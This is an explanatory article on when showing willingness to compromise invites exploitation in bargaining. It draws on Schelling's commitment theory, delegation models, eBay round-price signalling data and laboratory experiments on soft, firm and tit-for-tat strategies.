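# When showing willingness to compromise invites the other side to demand more

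## What it means to show flexibility, and how it can cost a bargainer

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, unions and employers over wages, and governments over tariffs and weapons. Each party would usually accept less than it asks for. This readiness is called openness to compromise, whether or not the other side can see it.

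Showing willingness to compromise may bring a deal sooner, and it makes the talks less likely to collapse over a gap that one of the parties would have closed. But the other side may also learn that holding out wins concessions. The problem arises in online sales, hostage negotiations and disputes between states. It also arises for AI systems that negotiate on people's behalf, since the other side may be able to read the rule such a system follows.

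### The terms, in one sale

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with a house sale from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose also that the seller would rather keep it than take less than $15,000. Each figure is a reservation value, or limit, meaning the worst terms a party would accept rather than have no deal. The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if there is no deal. Here, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money.

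The $5,000 between the two limits is the surplus, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. A price of $17,000 gives $2,000 of it to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Any price between the limits leaves both better off than walking away, so they disagree only about which price to choose. If they fail to agree, which is called a breakdown, neither gets any of the surplus.

Schelling set aside the part of bargaining in which the parties look for arrangements that benefit them both, as when an insurer pays a client cash instead of repairing the car. Flexibility in that search can increase the total gain they have to divide. Showing flexibility becomes risky when they are bargaining over the price of a house, because a concession there only moves money from one side to the other.

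When people call a buyer "open to compromise", they may mean only that the buyer is willing to talk. They may also mean that the buyer has a fallback if the seller refuses the first demand, such as raising a bid from $16,000 to $18,000. Or they may mean that the seller knows the buyer's limit, perhaps from seeing the buyer's finances.

A bargainer can have any one of these without the others. Schelling imagined a buyer who would really pay up to twenty thousand but has firmly resolved not to go above sixteen thousand. The seller knows about the twenty thousand limit, and the buyer has no fallback. Another buyer might have a generous fallback that the seller doesn't know about.

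Even willingness to talk can weaken a bargainer's position. In one of Schelling's examples, two governments are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one could improve its terms by threatening a punitive change in some other tariff. If the other government's representatives have authority to discuss only cheese and automobiles, the first government has to save the threat for another occasion.

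Bargainers mostly act as if they would lose money if the other side knew their limit. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports, as a general result of experiments, that buyers bid less than the most they would pay and sellers ask more than the least they would take. Some researchers had hoped that a bonus payment would stop players from doing this, but concluded that the urge to misrepresent was too strong for any bonus to work at a reasonable cost.

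### Why binding oneself can help

A buyer and seller who know each other's limits still have no obvious price to settle on. If they agree on $17,000, for example, the seller knows that the buyer would have paid more, and the buyer knows that the seller would have taken less. Schelling argues that one side concedes because it believes the other will not. A party that visibly cannot concede therefore has an advantage over one that can, for whom, in his words, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

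A commitment is a step that penalizes giving way later or makes it impossible. Schelling's buyer commits by making an enforceable bet with a third person, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $16,500 would then cost the buyer $21,500, and the house is worth only $20,000 to them. Any other price above $16,000 would also bring the total to more than the house is worth. The seller can accept $16,000, which is $1,000 better than keeping the house, or refuse out of spite. The buyer doesn't have to lie about the limit, because the bet has lowered it to $16,000.

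The bet works only if the seller sees and understands it. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, it is a "needless surrender of flexibility". Merely announcing that $16,000 is final would be cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing and binds nobody.

The seller also has to learn of the commitment in time. Schelling pictured two people bargaining by letter. A signed offer binds its writer at once, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives, so each may sign before reading the other's offer. If the buyer has committed to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

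A commitment also has to be hard to undo. The third person in the bet collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer will not do. That person's claim is worth almost nothing, so the seller could offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. The buyer and seller would then be bargaining as if the bet had never been made. Bets with many different people would be harder to cancel.

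In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled repeatedly seeing negotiators bind themselves by less artificial means during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Union officials who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that anything much below $2 would prove the negotiators incompetent. Management can then see that the officials would risk their posts by accepting less. Governments make public statements that stir up opinion against any concession, so leaders who concede face what political scientists call an audience cost. In each case, a party risks fixing itself to a position the other side cannot meet.

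Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the argument on 288 students in Jena, Germany. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses it. The sum was 12 euros, divided in whole euros. If the responder refused, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros. The students played 16 rounds, each time with a new partner.

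In the plain version, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In another, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not go below it afterwards. In a third, both players could commit at the same time. If players care only about money, responders with a visible commitment should demand 10 euros, because the proposer gets 2 euros whether or not they agree and so has no reason to refuse.

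No responder demanded 10. Visible commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, just over half of the total but well above the minimums that responders set when the minimums were hidden. Proposers in the plain game were much greedier than responders who held the equivalent advantage, and they grew greedier with experience. Proposers who could commit often did, typically to an equal split, although in theory they had nothing to gain.

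The most surprising result was that in the late rounds almost every pair reached an efficient deal in both versions with commitments, while players of the plain game kept losing money to refusals. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit this pattern best. On this account, a responder who commits to a very large share rules out the fair outcomes, and a proposer may be willing to lose money to punish that.

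Showing a limit helped responders in this experiment because the limit was firm and moderate. The laboratory also enforced every commitment, which few bargainers outside it can arrange.

### What a visible fallback is worth

Most bargainers keep a fallback and have to decide how much of it to show. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. One of them, the claimant, demands 60 but would settle for a fallback of 40. When the counterpart cannot see whether the claimant has a fallback, it yields to the demand with probability q.

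If the counterpart yields with probability q, a claimant with no fallback gets 60 when it yields and nothing otherwise, for an expected 60q. If the claimant has a fallback that the counterpart can see, the counterpart always refuses, because it keeps 60 by refusing and only 40 by yielding. The claimant then gets 40. If the fallback is hidden, the claimant gets 60 when the counterpart yields and 40 when it refuses, for an expected 60q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 20q.

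| Chance that the counterpart yields (q) | No fallback | Visible fallback | Hidden fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 40 | 53.3 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 40 | 58 |

The claimant does best with a hidden fallback in every row. If the claimant cannot hide a fallback, having none is better than having a visible one only if 60q is greater than 40, or q is greater than 2/3. At even odds, having no fallback leaves the claimant 10 worse off than having a visible one.

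At q = 0.5, the counterpart expects 20 against a claimant with no fallback, 60 against one with a visible fallback and 50 against one with a hidden fallback. The two parties together expect 50, 100 and 100. They lose half the surplus on average when the claimant is rigid. When the claimant has a visible fallback, they lose none of it, but the counterpart gets the larger part. A visibly flexible claimant therefore gets a smaller share than a rigid one but has fewer breakdowns.

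A fallback can hurt the claimant as much when the counterpart strongly suspects it as when the counterpart has proof. Let p be the probability the counterpart assigns to the fallback's existence. If the counterpart yields, it gets 40 for certain. If it refuses, it gets 60 if the fallback exists and nothing if it doesn't, or 60p on average. A counterpart that cares only about money will therefore refuse once p passes 2/3.

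The example treats q as the same whatever the counterpart sees, which leaves out one of Schelling's main points. A counterpart that cared only about money and could see there was no fallback would always yield, because 40 is better than nothing. Then q would be 1 and the claimant would get 60, more than any fallback brings in. But Chlaß and Miettinen note that responders in ultimatum games are very likely to refuse offers of 20 percent or less, so a claimant who committed to 85 might well end up with nothing. A demand for 60 is much closer to what proposers ordinarily ask.

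### Losing now and losing later

If the counterpart learns of a claimant's fallback before answering, the claimant's expected payoff at even odds drops from 50 to 40. That loss occurs within a single deal, but the claimant can also lose in later ones, once this counterpart or others have learned that the claimant gives way and demand more as a result. Both are forms of exploitation, which means demanding more from a party because it has shown that it will give way.

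Schelling explained how a concession can hurt a bargainer later. It brings the two positions closer together, but it also changes the opponent's estimate of how firm the bargainer is. If the bargainer had earlier claimed to be committed to a position, the concession exposes that claim as a fraud, and the opponent will doubt the next one.

Using the numbers above, suppose the counterpart has refused to give 60, and the claimant must either take 40 or walk away with nothing. The claimant is about to begin several similar negotiations with other counterparts, who will all hear what happened. Taking the 40 would reveal the fallback to them and lower the claimant's expectation in each of those negotiations from 50 to 40. With more than four such negotiations, the claimant would lose more in them than the 40 gained by conceding.

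A party with many negotiations ahead of it can use them as a reason to refuse concessions. Schelling's example is a union that bargains with many employers and faces a management that deals with no other union. The union can say convincingly that a concession here would hurt it in its other negotiations, but the management can't make the same argument. Two parties who will negotiate with each other again can both argue similarly that giving way now would change how the other treats them later.

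A party that has decided to concede needs an excuse so that it doesn't look weak. It may reinterpret its original position so that the new terms seem to fit it. In wage talks, it may shift the discussion to fringe benefits that nobody can convert exactly into a wage. An opponent who wants the deal may help by agreeing that the concession sets no precedent. Schelling saw that the opponent gives up part of the reward this way, since it can no longer treat the concession as a sign of weakness, but that the concession won't come otherwise.

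Keeping the final terms secret can protect a party from later claimants, who never learn that it gave way, but not from a counterpart who knows its fallback before answering. Secrecy also prevents the party from staking its reputation on standing firm, because others would have to know both its opening position and the outcome.

### Instructions to a delegate

Many parties bargain through a delegate, which may be an AI system or a person such as a salesperson, lawyer or sports agent. The party represented is the principal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent with an irreversible instruction to play a certain strategy as a device that commits the principal to that strategy. Schelling's example is a buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the agent's lack of authority to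 pay more is an advantage.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a small example to show what visibility adds. A proposer makes either a low offer or a high one. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $1. The high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses either offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing. The proposer knows this and makes the low offer.

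Now suppose the responder hires a delegate on a "tough" contract, which pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. A proposer who can read the contract will offer high, because the delegate would refuse a low offer and leave the proposer with nothing. The responder gets $5 minus the cost of the delegate, which is more than before if the delegate costs less than $4.

If the proposer cannot read the contract, the responder could have signed a "weak" one, which pays the delegate for accepting any offer. A low offer brings the proposer $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer brings $1 in either case. The proposer will make a high offer only if they think the chance of a weak contract is one in five or less. The proposer cannot rely on the responder's claim that the contract is tough, because a responder with a weak contract could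 say the same.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts generally cannot serve as commitments, in the sense that they leave the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. The result holds when everybody knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions will typically fail. A principal may then write terms purely to motivate the agent or share risk, and those terms can commit the agent as a side effect.

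Koçkesen and Ok found another way around the result. In many negotiations, the other side can see that the responder has sent a delegate, even if it cannot see the delegate's contract. A responder has no reason to pay someone to accept the same $1 that the responder could have accepted for free. A proposer who reasons this way will conclude that the contract is tough and make a high offer, but one who thinks the delegate was sent by mistake has no reason to do so. Koçkesen and Ok find the first interpretation more convincing because hiring someone takes time and thought. Their argument also assumes that the principal and delegate cannot renegotiate the contract once the game has begun.

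Visible contracts can support cooperation as well as hard bargaining. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which players act through delegates and everybody knows every contract. They showed that any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. Two firms that would otherwise compete away their profits could use such contracts to hold each other to a better arrangement. Later theorists have asked how far the idea extends to computer programs that read each other.

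It also matters when a principal can change the instructions. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* deals with two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before the final terms become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, although many more outcomes become possible. But if the responder in the example can show the proposer the final terms of a tough contract and then secretly tell the delegate to accept any offer, the proposer has no more reason to believe the contract than if it had stayed hidden. This is why Schelling's principal places himself too far from his messenger for new instructions to arrive before time runs out.

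In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran a laboratory experiment using a simple ultimatum game in which either side could act through a delegate. Proposers who used a delegate received a larger share, whether the rules required one or merely allowed it. These proposers were not using their delegates to commit themselves, so delegation must have some other advantage.

Chlaß and Miettinen report in their summary of the experiment that responders gained from sending a delegate when proposers could see the delegate's incentives. When proposers could not observe the delegation, responders' share fell, because proposers expected such a delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. By Katz's reasoning, hidden instructions should have made no difference.

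Principals cannot fix this just by saying who makes the decision, because some of them lie. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum game in which the proposer could delegate the decision to a third party and send the responder an unverifiable message about it. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but said they had delegated it.

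## Round-number prices on eBay

Any seller can call a price final, so buyers have little reason to believe it. A hint that the seller would take less is easier to believe because it invites lower offers, but that also makes it unclear why a seller would give one. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that many eBay sellers give this hint by asking for a round number. Items with asking prices at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower than items with similar prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell.

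### The Best Offer format

On an ordinary fixed-price listing, a buyer pays the asking price or leaves. If the seller turns on eBay's Best Offer feature, the buyer can also propose a different price. The seller then has 48 hours to accept, decline or make a counteroffer, and the buyer can accept it, counter again or look elsewhere.

In a 2016 draft of the paper, Backus and colleagues describe 10.5 million of these listings, posted between June 2012 and May 2013. Each was for a single collectible, such as a coin, stamp or toy, with an asking price from $50 to $550. About 2.8 million received an offer and 2.1 million sold. First offers averaged 63 percent of the asking price. On average, the first offer arrived after 28 days and a sale took 39 days.

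First offers, as a share of the asking price, were more than five percentage points lower at multiples of $100 than at neighbouring prices. An earlier version of the study, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2015), points out that a seller asking $200 could apparently get better offers by asking $198. Yet round prices were much more common than neighbouring ones, and even very experienced sellers used them.

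Asking $199.99 had almost the same effect as asking $200, so the effect seems to depend on the price being conventional, whether or not it ends in zeros. A price like $198 or $203 suggests that the seller has a particular figure in mind.

### What a round price costs and gains

To measure the effect, Backus and colleagues fitted a line through the results for listings priced within a few dollars of each round number, then calculated how far the results at the round number were from that line. The table gives the differences.

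| Asking price | First offer | Sale price | Days to first offer | Days to sale | Chance of sale within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$5.37 | −$5.58 | −11.0 | −13.8 | +4.8 points |
| $200 | −$11.42 | −$10.65 | −11.5 | −15.2 | +5.5 points |
| $300 | −$18.74 | −$17.04 | −9.9 | −11.2 | +4.1 points |
| $400 | −$24.61 | −$17.98 | −7.9 | −10.7 | +3.3 points |
| $500 | −$39.43 | −$35.76 | −9.4 | −10.3 | +3.1 points |

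The price discounts are all somewhat smaller when the comparison accounts for item category. Backus and colleagues put them at 5 to 8 percent of the asking price, or 8 to 12 percent of the seller's revenue from a sale. In return, sellers cut their waiting time by up to a third.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what an unsold item is worth to the seller. For listings near $100, the estimates imply that a seller with a precise price had a 13.3 percent chance of selling within 60 days, at an average price of about $82.30. With a round price, the chance was 18.1 percent and the average price about $76.70. If an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller, the round price brings in an average of about $14 per listing and the precise price about $11. The precise price is better for a seller who values the unsold item at more than about $61, including what it might fetch later.

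The averages are only a rough guide, because the sellers chose their own prices. A seller who asked $100 and refused every low offer would probably sell less often than other sellers who asked $100.

### Worse goods or careless sellers

Round prices might simply be more common on worse goods. A person selling a chipped vase may be more inclined to ask a round $100, and buyers who see the chip in the photograph will offer less whether or not the price is round. The data did not record such defects.

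Backus and colleagues dealt with this problem by using British listings that American buyers could also see. When a British buyer searching the site sees a price of £100, an American sees the same item and photograph with the price converted into dollars, which is almost never a round number. If buyers were reacting only to the item, both groups should lower their offers equally on items listed at £100.

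Across 2.3 million offers on about 600,000 listings, British buyers lowered their offers at round prices by more than other buyers did. The extra reduction was £2.21 at £100, £6.41 at £200 and £15.33 at £500. This is good evidence that the round price itself lowers offers, but the effect is only about 2 to 4 percent of the asking price, well below the main estimate.

American buyers also offered less when the price in pounds was round. They could see that price after clicking on an item, so Backus and colleagues treat the gap between the two groups as a lower bound on the effect. But Americans may also have offered less partly because the goods were worse. The test covers only the size of offers, so it doesn't show how much of the faster selling is due to the round price itself.

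More than 40 percent of sellers with at least ten listings used both round and other prices, so Backus and colleagues could also compare listings by the same seller. This reduced the estimated discount on the final price from $4.40 to $2.08 at $100, but only from $33.59 to $27.30 at $500. Lasting differences between sellers therefore explain about half of the discount at $100. Some sellers who use round prices may always be in a hurry, which would fit the signalling account, but sellers may also differ in other ways.

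Another possibility is that careless sellers pick round numbers and buyers take advantage of those sellers. Among listings priced between $85 and $115, the least experienced tenth of sellers asked exactly $100 in 16 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for the most experienced tenth. Some beginners probably round without much thought.

Carelessness explains the rest of the pattern less well. Compared with their own other listings, the most experienced sellers saw first offers fall more when they used a round price than beginners did. They also became more willing to accept any given offer. Round-price sellers sold sooner, whereas a seller who had no idea what an item was worth would have a reason to wait and collect offers.

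The behaviour of both sides also fits the idea that a round price is a signal buyers understand. Sellers who asked $100 accepted offers more often than sellers with precise prices nearby, when the offers were the same fraction of the asking price, and they asked for less if they countered. Each listing at $100 got about 0.7 more views a day than comparable listings, a large difference when the average was about two. Buyers chose which listings to open from a search page that showed little more than a title, a small photograph and the price.

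### Why buyers believe a signal that costs nothing

A round price is cheap talk because the seller could just as easily have chosen a precise price nearby and can still refuse any offer. Backus and colleagues use a model in which sellers differ only in patience to explain why buyers can still believe the signal.

In the model, buyers arrive one at a time and at random, and each would pay up to 1 for an item. The sellers have no use for the item. The market always has a patient seller, who doesn't mind when the sale happens, and sometimes also has an impatient one, who values money less the later it comes.

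Each seller tells the buyer either "weak" or "strong". The buyer picks a seller, and they agree on a price halfway between 1 and what the buyer thinks the seller could get by waiting. Suppose impatient sellers say "weak", patient sellers say "strong", and buyers know this. Suppose also that an impatient seller values a sale to the next buyer half as much as the same sale now.

A patient seller charges 1. This seller loses nothing by waiting, so they could get the same price from the next buyer as from the current one. If that price were 0.8, the halfway rule would raise it to 0.9, and applying the rule repeatedly would raise it to 1.

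An impatient seller charges 2/3. Waiting for the next buyer would be worth half of that, or 1/3, and 2/3 is halfway between 1/3 and 1. More generally, if the seller values the next sale at a fraction δ of a sale now, the price is 1/(2 − δ). When buyers arrive more often, δ is closer to 1 and the discount is smaller.

Buyers prefer the weak seller because they save 1/3 with that seller and nothing with the strong one. They are right to believe the signal as long as neither kind of seller wants to imitate the other. A patient seller who said "weak" would give up 1/3 of the price for a faster sale, which this seller doesn't value.

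If an impatient seller said "strong", the buyer would face two apparently strong sellers and choose between them at random. Half the time, the impatient seller would get 1. The other half, they would wait for the next buyer, which is worth 1/3. The average is 2/3, the same as the seller gets by saying "weak".

So the impatient seller does equally well by bluffing or admitting weakness. This is true for any value of δ, but it depends on the assumption that a buyer facing two strong sellers always buys, even though that buyer expects to pay 1 for something worth 1. If some of these buyers left instead, bluffing would be worse than admitting weakness.

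An impatient seller could also just ask for less, but Backus and colleagues suggest that buyers may take a low price as a sign of a poor item, whereas a round price signals only that the seller is ready to deal.

### Outside eBay

In *Too precise to pursue*, Lee, Loschelder and colleagues tested whether round prices attract negotiators. They asked 201 business students to imagine hiring an event space when they had time to negotiate with only one of two coordinators. One asked $21,947 and the other $22,000. About 82 percent chose the coordinator asking $22,000, although that price was higher. On average, they thought this coordinator would go down to about $19,100, and the other only to about $20,500.

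The round price always appeared on the left of the screen, which may have led more people to choose it. In a second experiment, with 440 students, Lee and colleagues varied the position, and 57 percent chose the round price, a weaker preference than before. The preference grew as the alternative became more precise. Only 36 percent chose the most precise prices, such as $348,889 instead of $350,000.

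The evidence from house sales is weaker. Backus and colleagues found that, among about 36,000 sales in Illinois, homes with asking prices at multiples of $50,000 sold for about $600 less than others. The difference was statistically clear only when they compared homes listed by the same agent. They had no data on offers or unsold homes, so they could not check whether the sellers got anything in return.

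Where buyers bid above the asking price, a round number can even raise the final price. In *Precision in a Seller's Market*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) studied home sales in Amsterdam in 2017, when about 70 percent of homes sold for more than the asking price. Among those homes, each additional zero at the end of the asking price was associated with a 0.6 percent higher selling price.

Leib and colleagues found the same reversal in an experiment with 1,809 people. A round asking price lowered offers from participants who had read that buyers usually bid below the asking price, and raised offers from those who had read that buyers usually bid above it. Leib and colleagues think people move away from a round number in larger steps in either direction.

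This could explain some of the low offers on eBay even if the seller isn't signaling anything. It doesn't explain why round-price sellers accept lower offers, and it fits poorly with the finding that $199.99 has the same effect as $200.

### When there is nobody else to attract

Flexible sellers in the eBay model gain because buyers choose them over other sellers. Two governments in a border dispute, or a union and the only employer in town, cannot gain this way because each side has only one counterpart. The same was true of the claimant in the earlier example, who had a demand of 60 and a fallback of 40.

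When two parties can deal only with each other, showing flexibility can help a party only by making talks less likely to break down. Backus and colleagues note that the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modelled this in 1989. A seller with a low reservation value has more to lose if talks fail, and may accept a worse price to make a deal more likely.

A seller who appears flexible may need a much higher chance of a deal to make up for the lower price. Suppose a seller facing a single buyer would get $82 by appearing firm and $77 by appearing flexible, roughly the eBay prices for items listed near $100. If the lowest price the seller would accept is $40, a deal is worth $42 to a firm seller and $37 to a flexible one. If the firm seller has a 50 percent chance of a deal, appearing flexible is better only if it raises that chance above about 57 percent. With a limit of $70, the chance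 would have to rise above about 86 percent. If a seller with a limit of $40 already had a 90 percent chance of a deal, appearing flexible would leave the seller worse off on average even if it made a deal certain.

eBay also offers some evidence about bargaining after a buyer and seller have begun to deal with each other. A buyer's first offer can be round too, but it does not bring in more sellers of that item. Backus and colleagues found that when sellers made counteroffers, they came down less in response to round offers than to precise ones. They suggest that a buyer may accept this in exchange for a better chance of a deal, though they measured only the counteroffers.

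## Laboratory experiments with soft, firm and reciprocating bargainers

The sellers in the eBay study chose their own prices, so buyers may have reacted partly to the kind of seller who picks a round number. In a laboratory, experimenters decide how flexible a bargainer will be, usually by pairing each participant with an accomplice or a computer program that follows a script.

Many of the early experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, Keiffer and Deutsch used a version in which each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and lost 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player gained 20 cents and the other lost 20.

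Cooperating in this game resembles a concession because, compared with defecting, it costs the player 10 cents and gives the partner 30 cents more, whatever the partner does.

### A partner who always cooperates

Keiffer and Deutsch recruited their subjects from Teachers College in New York and from Actors' Equity, the actors' union. Each subject sat alone and played 30 rounds, supposedly with another participant, but the partner's moves followed one of three scripts. The partner either cooperated in every round, defected in every round, or cooperated at first and then copied the subject's move from the previous round, a strategy known as tit for tat.

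The table shows how often subjects cooperated, on average, and what a partner following each script would have earned at those rates.

| Partner's script | Subjects' cooperative choices, out of 30 | Partner's earnings over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 17.2 | −$0.85 |
| Copies the subject's last choice | 21.7 | about +$1.30 |
| Always defects | 8.0 | −$0.60 |

Only the copying partner would have made money. The partner who always cooperated would have done slightly worse than the one who always defected, while the subjects facing the cooperative partner would have made about $4.28 each. These averages are imprecise because only six people faced each script.

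Keiffer and Deutsch's explanation is that a partner who always cooperates rewards whatever the subject does, so the subject has no reason to change from their initial choice. Against this partner, one subject cooperated in all 30 rounds and another only once. A copying partner rewards cooperation and punishes defection, so the subject can learn which choice works better. Five of the six subjects who faced the copying partner cooperated at least 19 times, though the sixth cooperated only once.

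The subjects also wrote down what they expected their partner to do, so Keiffer and Deutsch could measure exploitation as the share of times that a subject defected while expecting the partner to cooperate. In five of the six versions of the game, exploitation was highest against the partner who always cooperated and lowest against the one who copied. In one of those five, teams of three played against each other, and they cooperated about 10 times with the unconditional cooperator and 19 times with the copier.

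The sixth version reversed the result, although its payoffs were the same. It showed subjects how each choice affected their own and their partner's earnings. Cooperating gave the subject 10 cents and the partner nothing. Defecting gave the subject 20 cents and took 30 from the partner. Subjects cooperated with the unconditional partner in 26 of 30 rounds, but with the copying partner in only 13 or 14.

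Keiffer and Deutsch suspected that the display made defecting look too greedy, and that a copying partner who defected in return made greed seem acceptable. They had no data to test this. In two other versions, which broke down the same payoffs in ways that made the harm less obvious, subjects cooperated with the unconditional partner in fewer than 9 of 30 rounds. A generous bargainer may be fairly safe with people who can't avoid seeing what they are taking.

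The results of earlier experiments are mostly consistent with those of the other five versions. Keiffer and Deutsch cite several studies in which selfish or competitive players exploited a partner who cooperated whether or not they did, including *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965).

Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, tested eight factors that might protect a pacifist from exploitation. Pacifism reduced violence and exploitation most when the opponent felt close to the pacifist, knew the pacifist's intentions, had to justify their own behaviour afterwards, or played in front of a third party who took sides. Together, the eight factors accounted for more than half of the variation in opponents' behaviour.

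The two strongest predictors were the opponent's image of the pacifist and demand characteristics, which are cues about how the experimenter wants people to act. Some of the kindness in these experiments may therefore have been an attempt to do what the experimenter wanted, which would not help a pacifist outside the laboratory.

### Refusing to retaliate without giving in

A bargainer who doesn't want to be exploited can retaliate or make sure that the other side gains nothing from aggression. Deutsch's group compared these responses in a game that let players help, cooperate with, threaten or attack each other, or protect themselves. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) describes the scripts that the experimenters' accomplice followed.

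Under the "turn the other cheek" script, the accomplice answered threats and attacks by rewarding the subject, and otherwise cooperated. Under the "nonpunitive" script, the accomplice answered threats and attacks with self-protection and returned the subject's other behaviour in kind. Under the "deterrent" script, the accomplice threatened the subject after any uncooperative act and counterattacked when attacked.

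The nonpunitive script brought the most cooperation. Keiffer and Deutsch report Deutsch's explanation that this strategy doesn't return hostility or let the other side gain from it. Turning the other cheek lets an attacker gain, and a deterrent response can start a fight.

Other accomplices played "reformed sinners", who behaved aggressively for 15 rounds, suddenly disarmed, and then either turned the other cheek or followed the nonpunitive script.

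A second report, *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967), lists some flaws in the experiment before describing a repeat of it. Men and women were unevenly spread across the scripts. The researchers had also dropped many subjects who cooperated so readily that they never triggered the script's response to aggression, so the results apply mainly to people who start out difficult. The findings had also matched the researchers' expectations so closely that they automated the second experiment to avoid influencing it.

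The results were similar, except that bargainers who started out aggressive and then suddenly began answering even attacks with generosity won less cooperation than in the earlier results. Such a bargainer may not be able to count on generosity in return.

Experiments on threats suggest why a deterrent strategy can do badly. Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, reviews a 1960 experiment in which Deutsch and Robert Krauss had two players share a road that neither, one or both of them could block. Players did best when neither could block the road and worst when both could. Letting them talk didn't help much. In later related experiments, players who had lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate against a threat.

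### Hard and soft bargaining over a price

A person selling a car has more choices than a player in the prisoner's dilemma. The seller can open high or low, concede a lot or a little, and be friendly or curt. Researchers call bargainers "hardline" if they demand a lot and concede little, and "softline" if they concede readily in the hope that the other side will concede too.

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of these strategies in negotiations where one side's gain is the other's loss. The studies provided 135 comparisons of economic results and 30 of social and emotional ones, such as people's satisfaction or their view of the relationship. On average, hardline bargainers got better economic results and softline bargainers got better social and emotional ones. The trade-press article *Negotiation strategies*, which puts the number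 of participants at more than 7,000, stresses that the hard approach doesn't always win.

Higher opening demands are also associated with better deals. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* pools 90 studies with 16,334 participants and finds a strong correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation alone can't show how much the demand itself achieved, because a negotiator with a strong position has reason both to ask for more and to expect more.

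Even the wording of an offer can affect the outcome. For *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (2019), Jeong, Minson and colleagues sent either warm, friendly messages or tough, firm ones to people selling iPhones on the classifieds site Craigslist. The tough messages drew better counteroffers. In a laboratory sale, warm buyers paid 15 percent more, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2022).

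Sellers who dealt with a tough buyer in the laboratory were about as satisfied as the other sellers and enjoyed the conversation about as much. Yet the people Jeong and colleagues asked to predict the results expected warm negotiators to get better deals and be better liked.

Sellers may read a friendly message as a sign that the buyer will pay more, even though it doesn't reveal the buyer's limit or promise a higher bid. eBay buyers similarly read a round price as a sign that the seller will take less. If sellers do read friendliness this way, a bargainer can appear flexible without meaning to.

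These findings warrant caution because Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other studies. Gino denies the accusations. Many Co-Authors, a project that asks Gino's collaborators who collected the data for their joint papers, includes this paper. The accusations make it more valuable to repeat the experiments independently, though they don't show that these data are wrong.

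Anger can also win concessions. Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2023), in *Embracing Complexity*, describe experiments in which participants received messages from a counterpart over a computer. Participants conceded more to a counterpart who was angry about their offers than to one who was happy or showed no emotion. Boothby and colleagues think people may take anger as a sign that a negotiator is close to their limit, and so give way to avoid losing the deal. But people may also conclude that the negotiator is just an angry person, and may then get angry themselves, lie, retaliate or leave.

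### Concessions that shrink

A negotiator can make each concession smaller than the last to suggest, without getting angry, that they are near their limit. Tey, Schaerer, Madan and Swaab describe their 2021 experiments on this tactic in INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*.

MBA students bargained with a simulated landlord called Casey over the rent for a city-centre apartment. The advertised rent was $1,500. For some students, Casey lowered the asking rent by $100 three times, ending at $1,200. For others, Casey lowered it by $200, then $75, then $25, also ending at $1,200.

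The students' final offers averaged $811 among those who had seen equal steps and $879 among those who had seen shrinking steps. Casey had given up $300 in both cases, so the extra $68 came from how the concession was divided.

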